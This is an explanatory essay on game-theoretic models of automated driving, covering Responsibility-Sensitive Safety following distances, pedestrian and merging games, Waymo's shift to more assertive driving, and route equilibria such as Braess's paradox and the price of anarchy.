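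The filter fails when the adversary can also be behind the car. Suppose an automated car has joined a lane and has to stop for the car ahead. A driver behind who never brakes will hit it. Even if that driver starts 200 metres back, at 20 metres per second they will cover those 200 metres and the car's 50-metre stopping distance in 12.5 seconds. No gap is long enough to prevent the crash, so the filter would never allow the car to merge.

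*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) also argues that a car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot guarantee that none of them will hit it. A car that refused to enter such positions would have to stay parked.

### Assuming only reasonable behaviour

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed a middle course called *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*. It starts from the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Human drivers meet this duty by preparing for the worst *reasonable* behaviour of others, not for the worst possible behaviour. The model turns this into five rules:

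1. Do not hit anyone from behind.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Treat right of way as something others give, not something to take.
4. Be careful where visibility is limited.
5. Avoid an accident whenever you can do so without causing another.

The rules guarantee only that the car will not cause an accident, not that it will never be in one. This requires an exact definition of blame, which can be harder to write than it looks. For example, always holding the rear car at fault would be wrong when the car ahead rolls backwards down a hill into it.

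The first rule becomes a minimum following distance. The worst reasonable case is that the car ahead brakes hard, and the car behind keeps accelerating for its response time before it brakes too. The distance that still avoids a crash is

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)² / (2·b_own) − v_f² / (2·b_lead),

or zero if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a is the most the rear car may accelerate during that time, b_own is the least it will then brake and b_lead is the most the front car is expected to brake.

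If both cars travel at 20 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b_own = 4 and b_lead = 8, then d = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40.4 metres. The delay adds 15.4 metres to the 25 metres from the reachability example. The distance depends heavily on the assumed values. The last column shows how many cars an hour a lane could carry at this speed if every driver kept the given distance and every car were 5 metres long.

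| Assumptions | Safe gap | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 40.4 m | 1,590 |
| Response time of 1 second | 56.5 m | 1,170 |
| Car ahead can stop instantly | 65.4 m | 1,020 |
| Own braking of 6 instead of 4 | 22.0 m | 2,670 |

The first gap is almost exactly the two seconds that driving instructors recommend. Drivers often keep less. A busy motorway lane carries about 2,000 cars an hour, which at 20 metres per second leaves an average gap of about 31 metres. With the other numbers unchanged, a driver at that distance is assuming that the car ahead will not brake harder than about 5.8 metres per second squared. Drivers usually avoid a crash at this distance because few people brake that hard and because they look past the car in front for signs of trouble.

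A similar formula covers cars that meet head-on, as when one pulls out to overtake. Both are expected to brake, and the one on the wrong side of the road has to brake harder. If each car is travelling at 10 metres per second, with the same response time and acceleration, and the car in its own lane brakes at 3 metres per second squared and the other at 4, the safe distance is about 46 metres.

#### Why the rule works, and when it fails

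Whenever the gap falls below the safe distance, the rear car must make a "proper response". Its acceleration may not exceed a during the response time, and it must then brake by at least b_own until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Each dangerous episode therefore starts from a safe distance and ends without a collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use this to prove that the car will never hit the one ahead, provided the one ahead does not reverse or brake harder than b_lead. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proves the same result in KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving systems.

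The car can apply the rule to each neighbour separately and obey the strictest limit. This takes far less computation than solving a game with all of them at once, but it works only because the duties never conflict. If a car also had to speed up whenever someone approached fast from behind, it might have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

The proof does not determine the right value of b_lead. A high value extends the guarantee to more emergencies but makes the car extremely defensive, while a low one allows normal traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these numbers. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes the model's line between assertive and aggressive driving as a social one, because it depends on what a particular society accepts.

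Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also explain why they prefer to establish safety with a rule rather than a driving record. They put the human rate at one fatal accident per million hours. A car with that rate has a 37% chance of driving a million hours, or about 30 million miles, without a fatal accident. Showing that a car is a thousand times safer would take about 30 billion miles, and those miles would have to be driven again after any change to the planning software. Simulation does not solve this problem, because a new strategy may behave oddly and confuse real drivers but not simulated ones. This objection applies directly to self-play, which often produces unfamiliar driving.

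#### Merging under the rule

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' second rule lets a car cut in if it leaves the driver behind enough distance to respond. They reject the idea that a careful car must never make anyone else adjust, because such a car would need gaps so long that it would block traffic, much like Trautman and Krause's frozen robot.

That distance is still long. With the first set of numbers, a car joining at 20 metres per second needs 40 metres ahead of it and 40 behind, or about 86 metres including its own length. The average gap on the busy motorway is 31 metres, so someone has to make room first. The rule determines when the car may join, but not how it can get a large enough gap. A game model can help by predicting who will open one, and the rule can stop the car from acting on that prediction until the gap exists.

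### When the other driver does not play their part

Game-based plans can fail because the car has the wrong payoffs for the other driver, or because that driver does not follow the predicted equilibrium. *Game Projection and Robustness for Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* deals with the first problem. It defines the *robustness margin* of an equilibrium as the largest error in any player's costs that is certain to leave it an equilibrium:

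μ = ½ · min [cost to a player after switching alone − cost at the equilibrium],

where the minimum covers every player and every alternative action. The factor is one half because an error can make the equilibrium look worse and the alternative look better at the same time.

In the merge game, when A goes and B yields, A would lose 4 by switching and B would lose 99. The margin is half the smaller loss, or 2. The other pure equilibrium, in which B goes first, also has a margin of 2. A courteous B who gets 3 from yielding has payoffs that differ from the ordinary B's by up to 5. This is more than the margin, and the equilibrium in which B goes first disappears.

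The researchers calculated the margin for three simulated cars on a two-lane road, where a faster car was catching up with a slower one. Either car could move over, so there were two equilibria. Because the costs included priority rules, this was not a potential game, and the researchers replaced it with the closest potential game. The replacement changed the costs by at most 0.125 and the margin was 0.5, so both equilibria survived.

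Margins are larger when the players have fewer, more distinct actions. A driver who can choose only among accelerations of −3, −1, 1 and 3 would lose more by switching than one who can also choose the values in between. The researchers conclude that game models may be more reliable at predicting whether a driver will yield than how hard they will brake. If the error exceeds the margin, the computed plan may no longer be an equilibrium, but the amount any player could gain by leaving it is limited.

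The other driver may not do as predicted, even when the margin is large. In the lane-changing example, if each driver expects the other to move over, both stay where they are. A driver who has not seen the car is not taking its actions into account, and the margin does not measure how bad the result could be.

The loss from a wrong prediction can differ greatly between games. In the merge game, A's payoff drops from 2 to −100 if B fails to yield, while in the gap-sharing game the loss grows gradually. The table compares three plans for car 1, one of which allows for car 2 doing nothing.

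| Car 1's plan | Car 1's cost if car 2 responds as expected of a self-interested driver | Car 1's cost if car 2 does nothing | Car 2's cost if it responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead (0.40) | 0.80 | 2.72 | 1.28 |
| Nash (0.67) | 0.89 | 2.22 | 0.89 |
| Prepare for the worst (1.00) | 1.25 | 2.00 | 0.50 |

The leader relies on car 2 the most, so it does best when car 2 cooperates and worst when car 2 doesn't. The cautious plan limits the damage when car 2 doesn't cooperate, but when car 2 does, the plan raises car 1's cost by more than half and car 2 gets most of the benefit.

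Contingency planning, in which the car prepares a different way to continue for each possibility, reduces this trade-off when the car can safely wait for more evidence. Developers can also test cars with simulated drivers who make mistakes. In June 2026, Waymo presented a virtual human driver called ReD to help its robotaxis avoid accidents, and compared it to a behavioural crash dummy (Dent, 2026, *Waymo made a virtual human driver to improve its robotaxis*).

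### What a cautious car teaches other people

If everyone knows that a car will always yield, the other player's best response in the merge game is always to go, which gives that player 2 and the car −1 each time. A cautious car can also lose its safety gap on the motorway, because a gap of 40 metres leaves room for others to cut in, and the car has to drop back each time to restore the distance.

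Waiting for one pedestrian delays a car only briefly, but a busy street has a stream of them. If each crossing holds up a car for 5 seconds and someone steps out every 10 seconds, the car spends half its time standing still. Soni and Fox describe this as a way the freezing robot problem can return, because people learn that they can push in front of the robot at any time.

In their model, the car avoids this by keeping a small chance of not yielding. In the merge game's mixed equilibrium, that chance is 3.9% for a crash penalty of 100 and about four in a million for a penalty of a million. The threat has to be real, so a developer would have to build a car that occasionally does not stop for a person.

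Soni and Fox suggest replacing the threat of a collision with a milder and more frequent one, such as coming uncomfortably close. But the milder the threat, the more often the car has to carry it out. If the discomfort counts as a loss of only 5, the car has to go in half of the encounters, which would make close passes an ordinary part of walking in a city.

### Millard-Ball's crosswalk argument

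Adam Millard-Ball, a planning researcher, worked out what caution could do to whole cities in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018). *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) is a shorter statement of the same argument, which runs as follows:

1. Pedestrians usually wait for cars today, even where they have the right of way. They have far more to lose from a collision, and the driver may be drunk or distracted.
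2. An automated car is never drunk or distracted, and it obeys the law. A pedestrian who knows this can step out safely, as long as the car has room to brake.
3. Pedestrians therefore cross wherever they like, and cyclists ride in the middle of the lane.
4. Automated cars become slow in dense cities, and some people walk or cycle instead.

The merge game's payoffs can illustrate the change between the first two steps. Suppose a pedestrian loses 10,000 in a crash, gains 2 by crossing first and loses 1 by waiting. Crossing is better than waiting only if the chance that the car fails to stop is below 3/10,002, or about one in 3,300. If a human driver fails to stop once in 1,000 encounters, crossing has an expected payoff of about −8, so the pedestrian waits. With the same payoffs, if an automated car fails to stop once in 100,000 encounters, crossing has an expected payoff of about 1.9, so the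 pedestrian crosses.

Millard-Ball doesn't treat this outcome as simply bad. Planners could keep cars moving with fences, fewer crosswalks and more fines for jaywalking, or they could redesign streets around pedestrians. The argument also applies to automated cars, which might cut in front of one another when they predict that the other will brake.

One objection is that pedestrians can exploit a car's caution only if they know it is automated. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars Into Traffic Jam Hell* reports that Millard-Ball raised this himself, saying people may keep waiting while human-driven and automated cars share the streets. The objection is weaker for today's robotaxis, whose roof sensors make them easy to recognise, than for private cars with hidden sensors.

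Stopping distance also limits a pedestrian's power to make a car yield. A car at 13 metres per second (about 30 miles an hour) that responds in half a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 21 metres to stop. Anyone who steps out closer than that is in danger, even if the car is programmed to yield. Millard-Ball's argument allows for this, so it predicts that pedestrians will cross more boldly in front of distant cars, but not that they will step out in front of cars too close to stop.

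The most serious objection is that automated cars don't always yield. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) reports that in late 2024 the Washington Post journalist Geoffrey Fowler recorded more than a dozen Waymos driving past as he tried to use a marked crosswalk in San Francisco. Recordings from one crosswalk can't show how often this happens across a fleet, but they do show that a pedestrian could not count on a Waymo to stop. Companies choose how much their cars yield, and they can change this when people start to take advantage of it.

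### Evidence from people on foot

The argument has been hard to test because people must first learn that a car will always stop. Millard-Ball had not tried it in person when UC Santa Cruz's *Driving Change* described the theory. In *Pedestrian and Passenger Interaction with Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), researchers sent an automated car towards a crosswalk where it always stopped, but they kept this from participants to preserve their sense of risk. That makes sense for studying first encounters, but Millard-Ball's prediction depends on people knowing that the car will stop.

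Soni and Fox's experiment slightly supports his view. The participants who had forced emergency stops said that they would have been less aggressive without a safety operator on board. They pushed ahead because they trusted something to stop the car. But there were only three of them, and the car moved slower than walking pace.

Pedestrians won 57% of their conflicts with the car in that experiment. This is weak evidence of who would win on a street, because the experimenters moved the car's starting point closer after each pedestrian win and farther away after each car win, to keep the contests even.

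### Robotaxis become more assertive

Waymo has moved away from the extreme caution that Millard-Ball assumed. SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (June 2025) reported that Waymo's cars had begun to roll forward at crosswalks when a pedestrian had nearly cleared the road. David Margines, a director of product management at Waymo, said that an assertive driver is more predictable because they do what others on the road expect. This is a claim about equilibrium selection. If human drivers expect a car with priority to take it, a car that hesitates breaks the convention and becomes harder to predict. Margines also said that driving more like humans had made the cars safer, although SFist had not seen the data.

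In December 2025, Chris Ludwick, another Waymo manager, told the Wall Street Journal that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive" (Bindley, 2025, *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*). He said this was necessary to expand in San Francisco's busy traffic, because cars that are too passive become disruptive. The cars will now cross a double yellow line to get around a stopped delivery truck, as human drivers do. Ludwick defended this by saying that traffic rules can conflict, since drivers must not cross the line but must not block the road either.

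After the change, a regular passenger in San Francisco who had avoided taking Waymos downtown found them as capable as an Uber driver. A pedestrian there was startled when one accelerated as soon as he had passed in front of it. If many pedestrians are startled this way, they should become more hesitant to step out, the opposite of what Millard-Ball predicted. Bindley's witnesses are too few to show whether this is happening.

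Some of the new behaviour was illegal. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo that had made a U-turn at a no-U-turn sign, but could not ticket it because it had no driver. Bindley noted that the law was about to change. Waymo said its cars are designed to follow the rules of the road. Hoodline (2026), citing Autoblog, reports that federal investigators opened inquiries after Waymos allegedly passed stopped school buses at least 19 times before a software recall, and again afterwards. The reports do not establish whether the cause was assertive programming or a failure to recognise the buses.

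#### California's freeway ban

In the strongest action by a regulator, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November 2026, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the department pointed to repeated entries into construction zones, including three cars that drove into a closure on Highway 101. Waymo replied that nobody had been hurt and nothing had been hit there, and that it was working with officials to resume. It also stopped freeway rides in its other markets (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

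The department's other example was closer to a failed negotiation. On 6 November, highway patrol cars were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 while workers cleared debris. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes a video of a Waymo edging towards an opening near the patrol cars, hesitating, and returning to its lane after the officers close the gap. Among ordinary drivers, edging towards a gap is a reasonable way to find out whether someone will let you in. But the officers were ordering traffic to stay back, and the car probably responded as if they were drivers deciding whether to yield. Keeping a safe following distance would not have prevented this, because that rule is meant to prevent collisions, not to keep cars off closed roads.

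Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo issued a recall on 20 November, carried out as a software update, for problems with closed freeway lanes and with intersections where people direct traffic by hand. Neither the ban nor the recall was about pushing in front of other drivers.

#### Did assertiveness make the cars less safe?

Waymo's crash figures do not suggest that more assertive driving made its cars less safe. When Bindley wrote in December 2025, Waymo reported 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers over 100 million miles. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven more than 270 million miles in five metropolitan areas, and over that distance it reports 95% fewer such crashes and 82% fewer crashes with any injury. Most of those miles came after the first reports of more assertive driving.

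The comparison cannot isolate the effect of assertiveness, because Waymo also changed its software in other ways and expanded its service. Deaths are harder to compare than injuries. At the rate that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use, human drivers would have about nine fatal accidents in 270 million miles. That distance is enough to reveal a large difference, but showing a thousandfold difference would take 30 billion miles. In January 2026, before the latest figures, Zipper (2026) argued in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that the question was open. The later injury figures are strong evidence that Waymo's cars are safer overall, but a test of assertiveness would need to compare the same cars on the same streets with different settings.

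## Do drivers' best choices add up to good traffic?

The way people drive causes delay as well as crashes, and delay depends on thousands of drivers at once. On a busy commuter route, one more car might add a hundredth of a minute to everyone else's trip. Because each car has such a small effect, a driver doesn't need to predict what any particular driver will do, but still needs to guess how many cars will take each road.

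### Wardrop's equilibrium

In *Some Theoretical Aspects of Road Traffic Research* (1952), John Glen Wardrop gave two possible answers to how drivers divide among several routes to the same place. In the first, now called a *Wardrop equilibrium*, every route in use takes equally long, and no unused route would be faster. This is a Nash equilibrium among drivers who each have a negligible effect on travel times, because none can save time by switching routes alone. In the second, drivers divide so that the average journey time is as low as possible. Wardrop thought the equilibrium quite likely in practice. In an example with three routes, the division with the lowest average journey time saved little time compared with the equilibrium.

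### Braess's paradox

The difference can be much larger. In 1968, the mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that a new road can make every driver slower. Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End, through either A or B:

- Start–A takes (number of cars)/100 minutes, and A–End always takes 45 minutes.
- Start–B always takes 45 minutes, and B–End takes (number of cars)/100 minutes.

In equilibrium, 2,000 drivers take each route, and every trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. The city then opens a link from A to B that takes no time at all. The first driver to go Start–A–B–End needs about 40 minutes, so others follow. Even if all 4,000 drivers use the narrow road to A, it takes 40 minutes, which is faster than the 45-minute road to B. The same is true of the two roads into End. Everyone therefore takes the link, and every trip takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. A driver who went back to an old route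 alone would need 85 minutes.

With fewer than 3,000 drivers, the link makes trips shorter. Between 3,000 and 9,000, it makes them longer, and above 9,000 nobody uses it.

People often cite Seoul, where traffic sped up after the city removed the Cheonggye Expressway, as a real case of Braess's paradox. The speedup is weak evidence for Braess's explanation, because some people stop making trips when a road closes, which also reduces traffic.

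### The price of anarchy

A planner who could assign routes would send 500 of the 4,000 drivers over the link. Each narrow road would then carry 2,250 cars and take 22.5 minutes. The 500 drivers would take 45 minutes and the other 3,500 would take 67.5, for an average of 64.7. This assignment is not an equilibrium, because any of the 3,500 could save 22.5 minutes by using the link.

The *price of anarchy* is the total travel time in equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total. In this example it is 80/64.7, or about 1.24. Roughgarden and Tardos proved in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* (2001) that it never exceeds 4/3 in any network where travel times rise linearly with traffic. Braess's network reaches that limit with 4,500 drivers, when the average trip takes 90 minutes in equilibrium and could take 67.5.

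Real delays usually rise more steeply than this. In a formula traffic engineers often use, delay grows with the fourth power of the number of cars, which raises the limit to about 2.15. If travel times can rise arbitrarily steeply, there is no limit. But Roughgarden and Tardos also proved that selfish drivers' total travel time never exceeds that of twice as many drivers on ideal routes.

Tolls can make drivers' best choices match the planner's division. When a narrow road carries 2,250 cars, one more car delays each of them by 0.01 minutes, or 22.5 minutes in total. If each narrow road charges a toll that drivers value at 22.5 minutes, the route over the link takes 45 minutes plus two tolls, equivalent to 90 minutes. The other routes take 67.5 minutes plus one toll, also equivalent to 90 minutes. No driver gains by switching routes, so the planner's division is now an equilibrium.

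### Why selfish route changes settle down

The economist Robert Rosenthal explained in 1973 why drivers who keep switching routes eventually stop. In a *congestion game*, each player chooses a set of resources, such as the links of a route, and the cost of each resource depends only on how many players use it. If a link takes time c(n) with n cars on it, Rosenthal calculated c(1) + c(2) + … + c(n) for each link and added up these sums over all links.

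When a driver leaves a link with n cars, this sum falls by c(n), the time the driver was spending there. When the driver joins a link that had m cars, the sum rises by c(m + 1), the time the driver will spend there. The sum therefore changes by exactly as much as the driver's travel time, which makes this a potential game. Every switch that saves a driver time lowers the sum, so the switching must eventually end at a Nash equilibrium.

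Total travel time can rise even as Rosenthal's sum falls. Suppose 2,000 drivers in Braess's network already use the link, so that each narrow road carries 3,000 cars. The next driver to switch to the link saves about 15 minutes but adds a total of 30 minutes to the other drivers' trips.

The argument also assumes that drivers switch one at a time. Varga (2017) notes in *Game Theory Models for the Verification of the Collective Behaviour* that automated cars would instead choose routes from live data as they enter the network. If the data show that one of two similar roads is faster, every car that enters may choose it until the other looks faster. Cars that set out later can also affect a car's travel time, because they may take a quicker road and reach a junction at the same time. Varga reports proofs that such traffic may never settle, and that drivers can end up worse off than without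 live data. Cars could send their intended routes to a central service that forecasts congestion. This helps, but it does not guarantee an equilibrium when many cars decide at the same moment.

### Shorter gaps and mixed traffic

Automated cars can react faster than people, so they may be able to follow more closely and fit more cars on a road. Lazar, Coogan and Pedarsani (2018), in *Routing for Traffic Networks with Mixed Autonomy*, calculate a road's capacity from the average space that a car takes up. Suppose that at 20 metres per second a human-driven car takes up 36 metres, including the gap in front, while an automated car half a second behind another takes up 15. The number of cars that a lane can carry per hour then depends on whom the automated cars will follow closely:

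| Traffic | Average space per car | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| All human-driven | 36 m | 2,000 |
| Half automated, close only behind each other | 30.75 m | 2,340 |
| Half automated, close behind anyone | 25.5 m | 2,820 |
| All automated | 15 m | 4,800 |

These gains depend on short gaps being safe. An automated car that kept the 40-metre gap from the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety example would take up more road space than a human-driven car does.

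When human-driven and automated cars use different amounts of space, a road's travel time depends on the mix of cars as well as their number. Rosenthal's argument no longer applies, and neither does the 4/3 limit. Lazar and colleagues show with a two-road example that the price of anarchy in mixed traffic has no general limit.

In a similar example, 1,000 human drivers and 2,000 automated cars choose between a ring road, which always takes 60 minutes, and a tunnel. In the tunnel, a human-driven car uses four times as much space as an automated one, and the trip takes (4 × human-driven cars + automated cars)/100 minutes. In equilibrium everyone takes the tunnel, which then takes 60 minutes. If the human drivers took the ring road instead, their trips would still take 60 minutes, while the automated cars would get through the tunnel in 20. Total travel time would fall from 180,000 minutes to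 100,000, so the price of anarchy is 1.8.

The main result of Lazar and colleagues is an upper limit on the price of anarchy. The limit depends on how steeply travel times rise with traffic and on k, the largest ratio between the space that the two kinds of car use on the same road. If travel times rise linearly, the limit is the smaller of 4k/3 and 4/(4 − k), though the second formula applies only when k is below 4. At k = 1 the limit is the usual 4/3, and at k = 2 it is 2. At k = 4, which they consider the top of the realistic range, it is about 5.3.

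A high price of anarchy does not mean that automated cars have slowed anyone down. If all 3,000 drivers in the example were human, half would take the tunnel, and everyone would still need 60 minutes. The automated cars free up space in the tunnel, but other drivers fill it until the tunnel is no longer faster.

### Fleets that route many cars

A company that routes thousands of cars is a single player, so it has a reason to consider the delays its cars cause one another. Suppose one fleet controls 1,000 of the 4,000 cars in Braess's network after the link opens.

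| What the 1,000 cars do | Their average time | Other drivers' time | Average for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each picks its own fastest route | 80 min | 80 min | 80 min |
| The fleet minimises its own average | 78.75 min | 75 min | 75.9 min |
| The fleet minimises everyone's total | 80 min | 70 min | 72.5 min |

The selfish fleet sends half of its cars by the old routes. This reduces traffic on the narrow roads, but most of the benefit goes to drivers outside the fleet. A fleet that cares about everyone sends all of its cars by the old routes, which makes other drivers' trips 10 minutes shorter, while the fleet's own trips take no longer than before.

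Unselfish routing can increase total travel time. Yi and Wei (2026), in *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents*, study cars that each choose the route that adds least to everyone's total time. Such cars never increase the total if every route passes through the same junctions in the same order, and they have no effect if all routes take equally long when empty. But in a version of Braess's network with an extra direct road, the total time rose as the share of these cars grew from zero to about 5%. The unselfish cars take a slower road to relieve the others, assuming that human drivers will stay on their routes. The human drivers then change routes, and they save less time than the unselfish cars lose.

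Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026) tested similar ideas in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, using a simulation of 1,035 vehicles on the streets of Ingolstadt, Germany. Human drivers first spent 300 simulated days settling into their routes. Automated cars then replaced 40% of them and learned their own routes by trial and error. When each automated car tried to minimize only its own travel time, the automated cars' trips became 3.7% shorter on average, while human drivers' trips became 1.7% longer.

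The researchers then added a penalty for the delay that each car caused, measured by rerunning the day without that car. With a small weight on this penalty, human drivers' trips were only 1.1% longer than before, and the automated cars did no worse. A larger weight helped human drivers slightly more but slowed the automated cars so much that overall travel time increased. These effects are small and come from three repetitions. The simulated people also kept their old habits after the automated cars arrived, whereas real drivers would probably change routes and recover some of the lost time.

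Unselfish cars also do worse than selfish ones, so a passenger who could choose would pick a selfish car. When only the 10% of automated cars with the most influence on traffic had the penalty, their trips became 0.2% longer, while the other automated cars' trips became 4.2% shorter.

A fleet operator may also aim to win as many customers as possible, rather than to shorten trips. *Market share maximizing strategies of CAV fleet operators may cause chaos* (Jamróz, Kucharski and Watling, 2025) analyses such an operator and finds that, if people differ in how much they like automated driving, its best strategy can be to vary its routes at random from day to day. Suppose it jams one of two roads each day, so that one takes 60 minutes and the other 20. Independent drivers can't tell which road is faster, so they average 40 minutes. The operator can send customers who might otherwise leave by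 the fast road on 80% of days, for an average of 28 minutes, and send those who like automated driving enough to stay by the slow road. The model shows that competition between fleets and independent drivers need not lead to predictable traffic, but it is theoretical, with one origin, one destination and separate roads between them, and no company is known to do this.

### Late merging and close following

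In a *social dilemma*, each player's best choice leaves the group worse off. Traffic has small social dilemmas. Suppose 60 cars are queuing for an exit that lets one car through every 2 seconds. A driver who passes them all and pushes in at the front saves 2 minutes. Each of the 60 drivers loses 2 seconds, or 2 minutes in total, so the group's total waiting time is unchanged. But if the driver at the front has to brake and all 60 drivers lose another second, the group loses a minute overall.

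*When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (2026) models such drivers at a ramp where entering and exiting cars cross paths, and compares their selfish choices with those that minimise total delay. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) uses payoff tables built from data to look for dilemmas between a driver changing lanes and the driver behind, and simulates how cooperation might evolve as automated cars join traffic. A courteous planner like Sun and colleagues' would hold back in these cases, but only for the driver it was designed to consider.

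Following closely has a similar effect. A driver who leaves little room must brake harder than the car ahead, and the next driver harder still, until cars farther back stop completely. This creates a *stop-and-go wave*, which moves backwards through traffic even without an accident or bottleneck.

### Cars that smooth traffic

One car can damp a stop-and-go wave by holding a steady speed. If the car ahead repeatedly drives at 20 metres per second for 10 seconds and then stops for 10 seconds, a car that holds 10 metres per second covers the same distance without stopping. The gap in front of it grows to 100 metres before closing. On a road with several lanes, other drivers may move into the gap, and each one delays the car by about 2 seconds. The drivers behind get a smoother trip whether or not they leave room too.

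*Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) describes tests on a circular track where drivers only had to keep a safe distance. A wave of braking and speeding up formed and, after about 90 seconds, had reached every car. One automated car then smoothed out the wave, which returned when a person took over driving that car. This is strong evidence that the automated driving made the difference, but the track had a single lane, so the tests don't show what happens when other drivers can cut in.

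Researchers later tested 100 automated vehicles in ordinary traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. In one part of the test, Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (*Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, 2023) found that a single controlled car in one of four lanes reduced swings in speed and speed differences between vehicles. This is weaker evidence than the track test because traffic on an open motorway also changes for other reasons, but the conditions were far more realistic.

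*Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) uses nine weeks of morning rush hours, recorded by 276 cameras along 4.2 miles of the same motorway, to estimate how much emissions could fall without the waves. A few controlled cars may achieve only part of that reduction. *Socially Compliant Control of Autonomous Vehicles with Application to Eco-Driving* (2024) uses an angle like social value orientation to set how much weight an automated car gives the interests of the driver behind relative to its own. A single car can use this method because it needs no communication between vehicles, but the car's owner has little reason to choose an angle that gives the other driver much weight.
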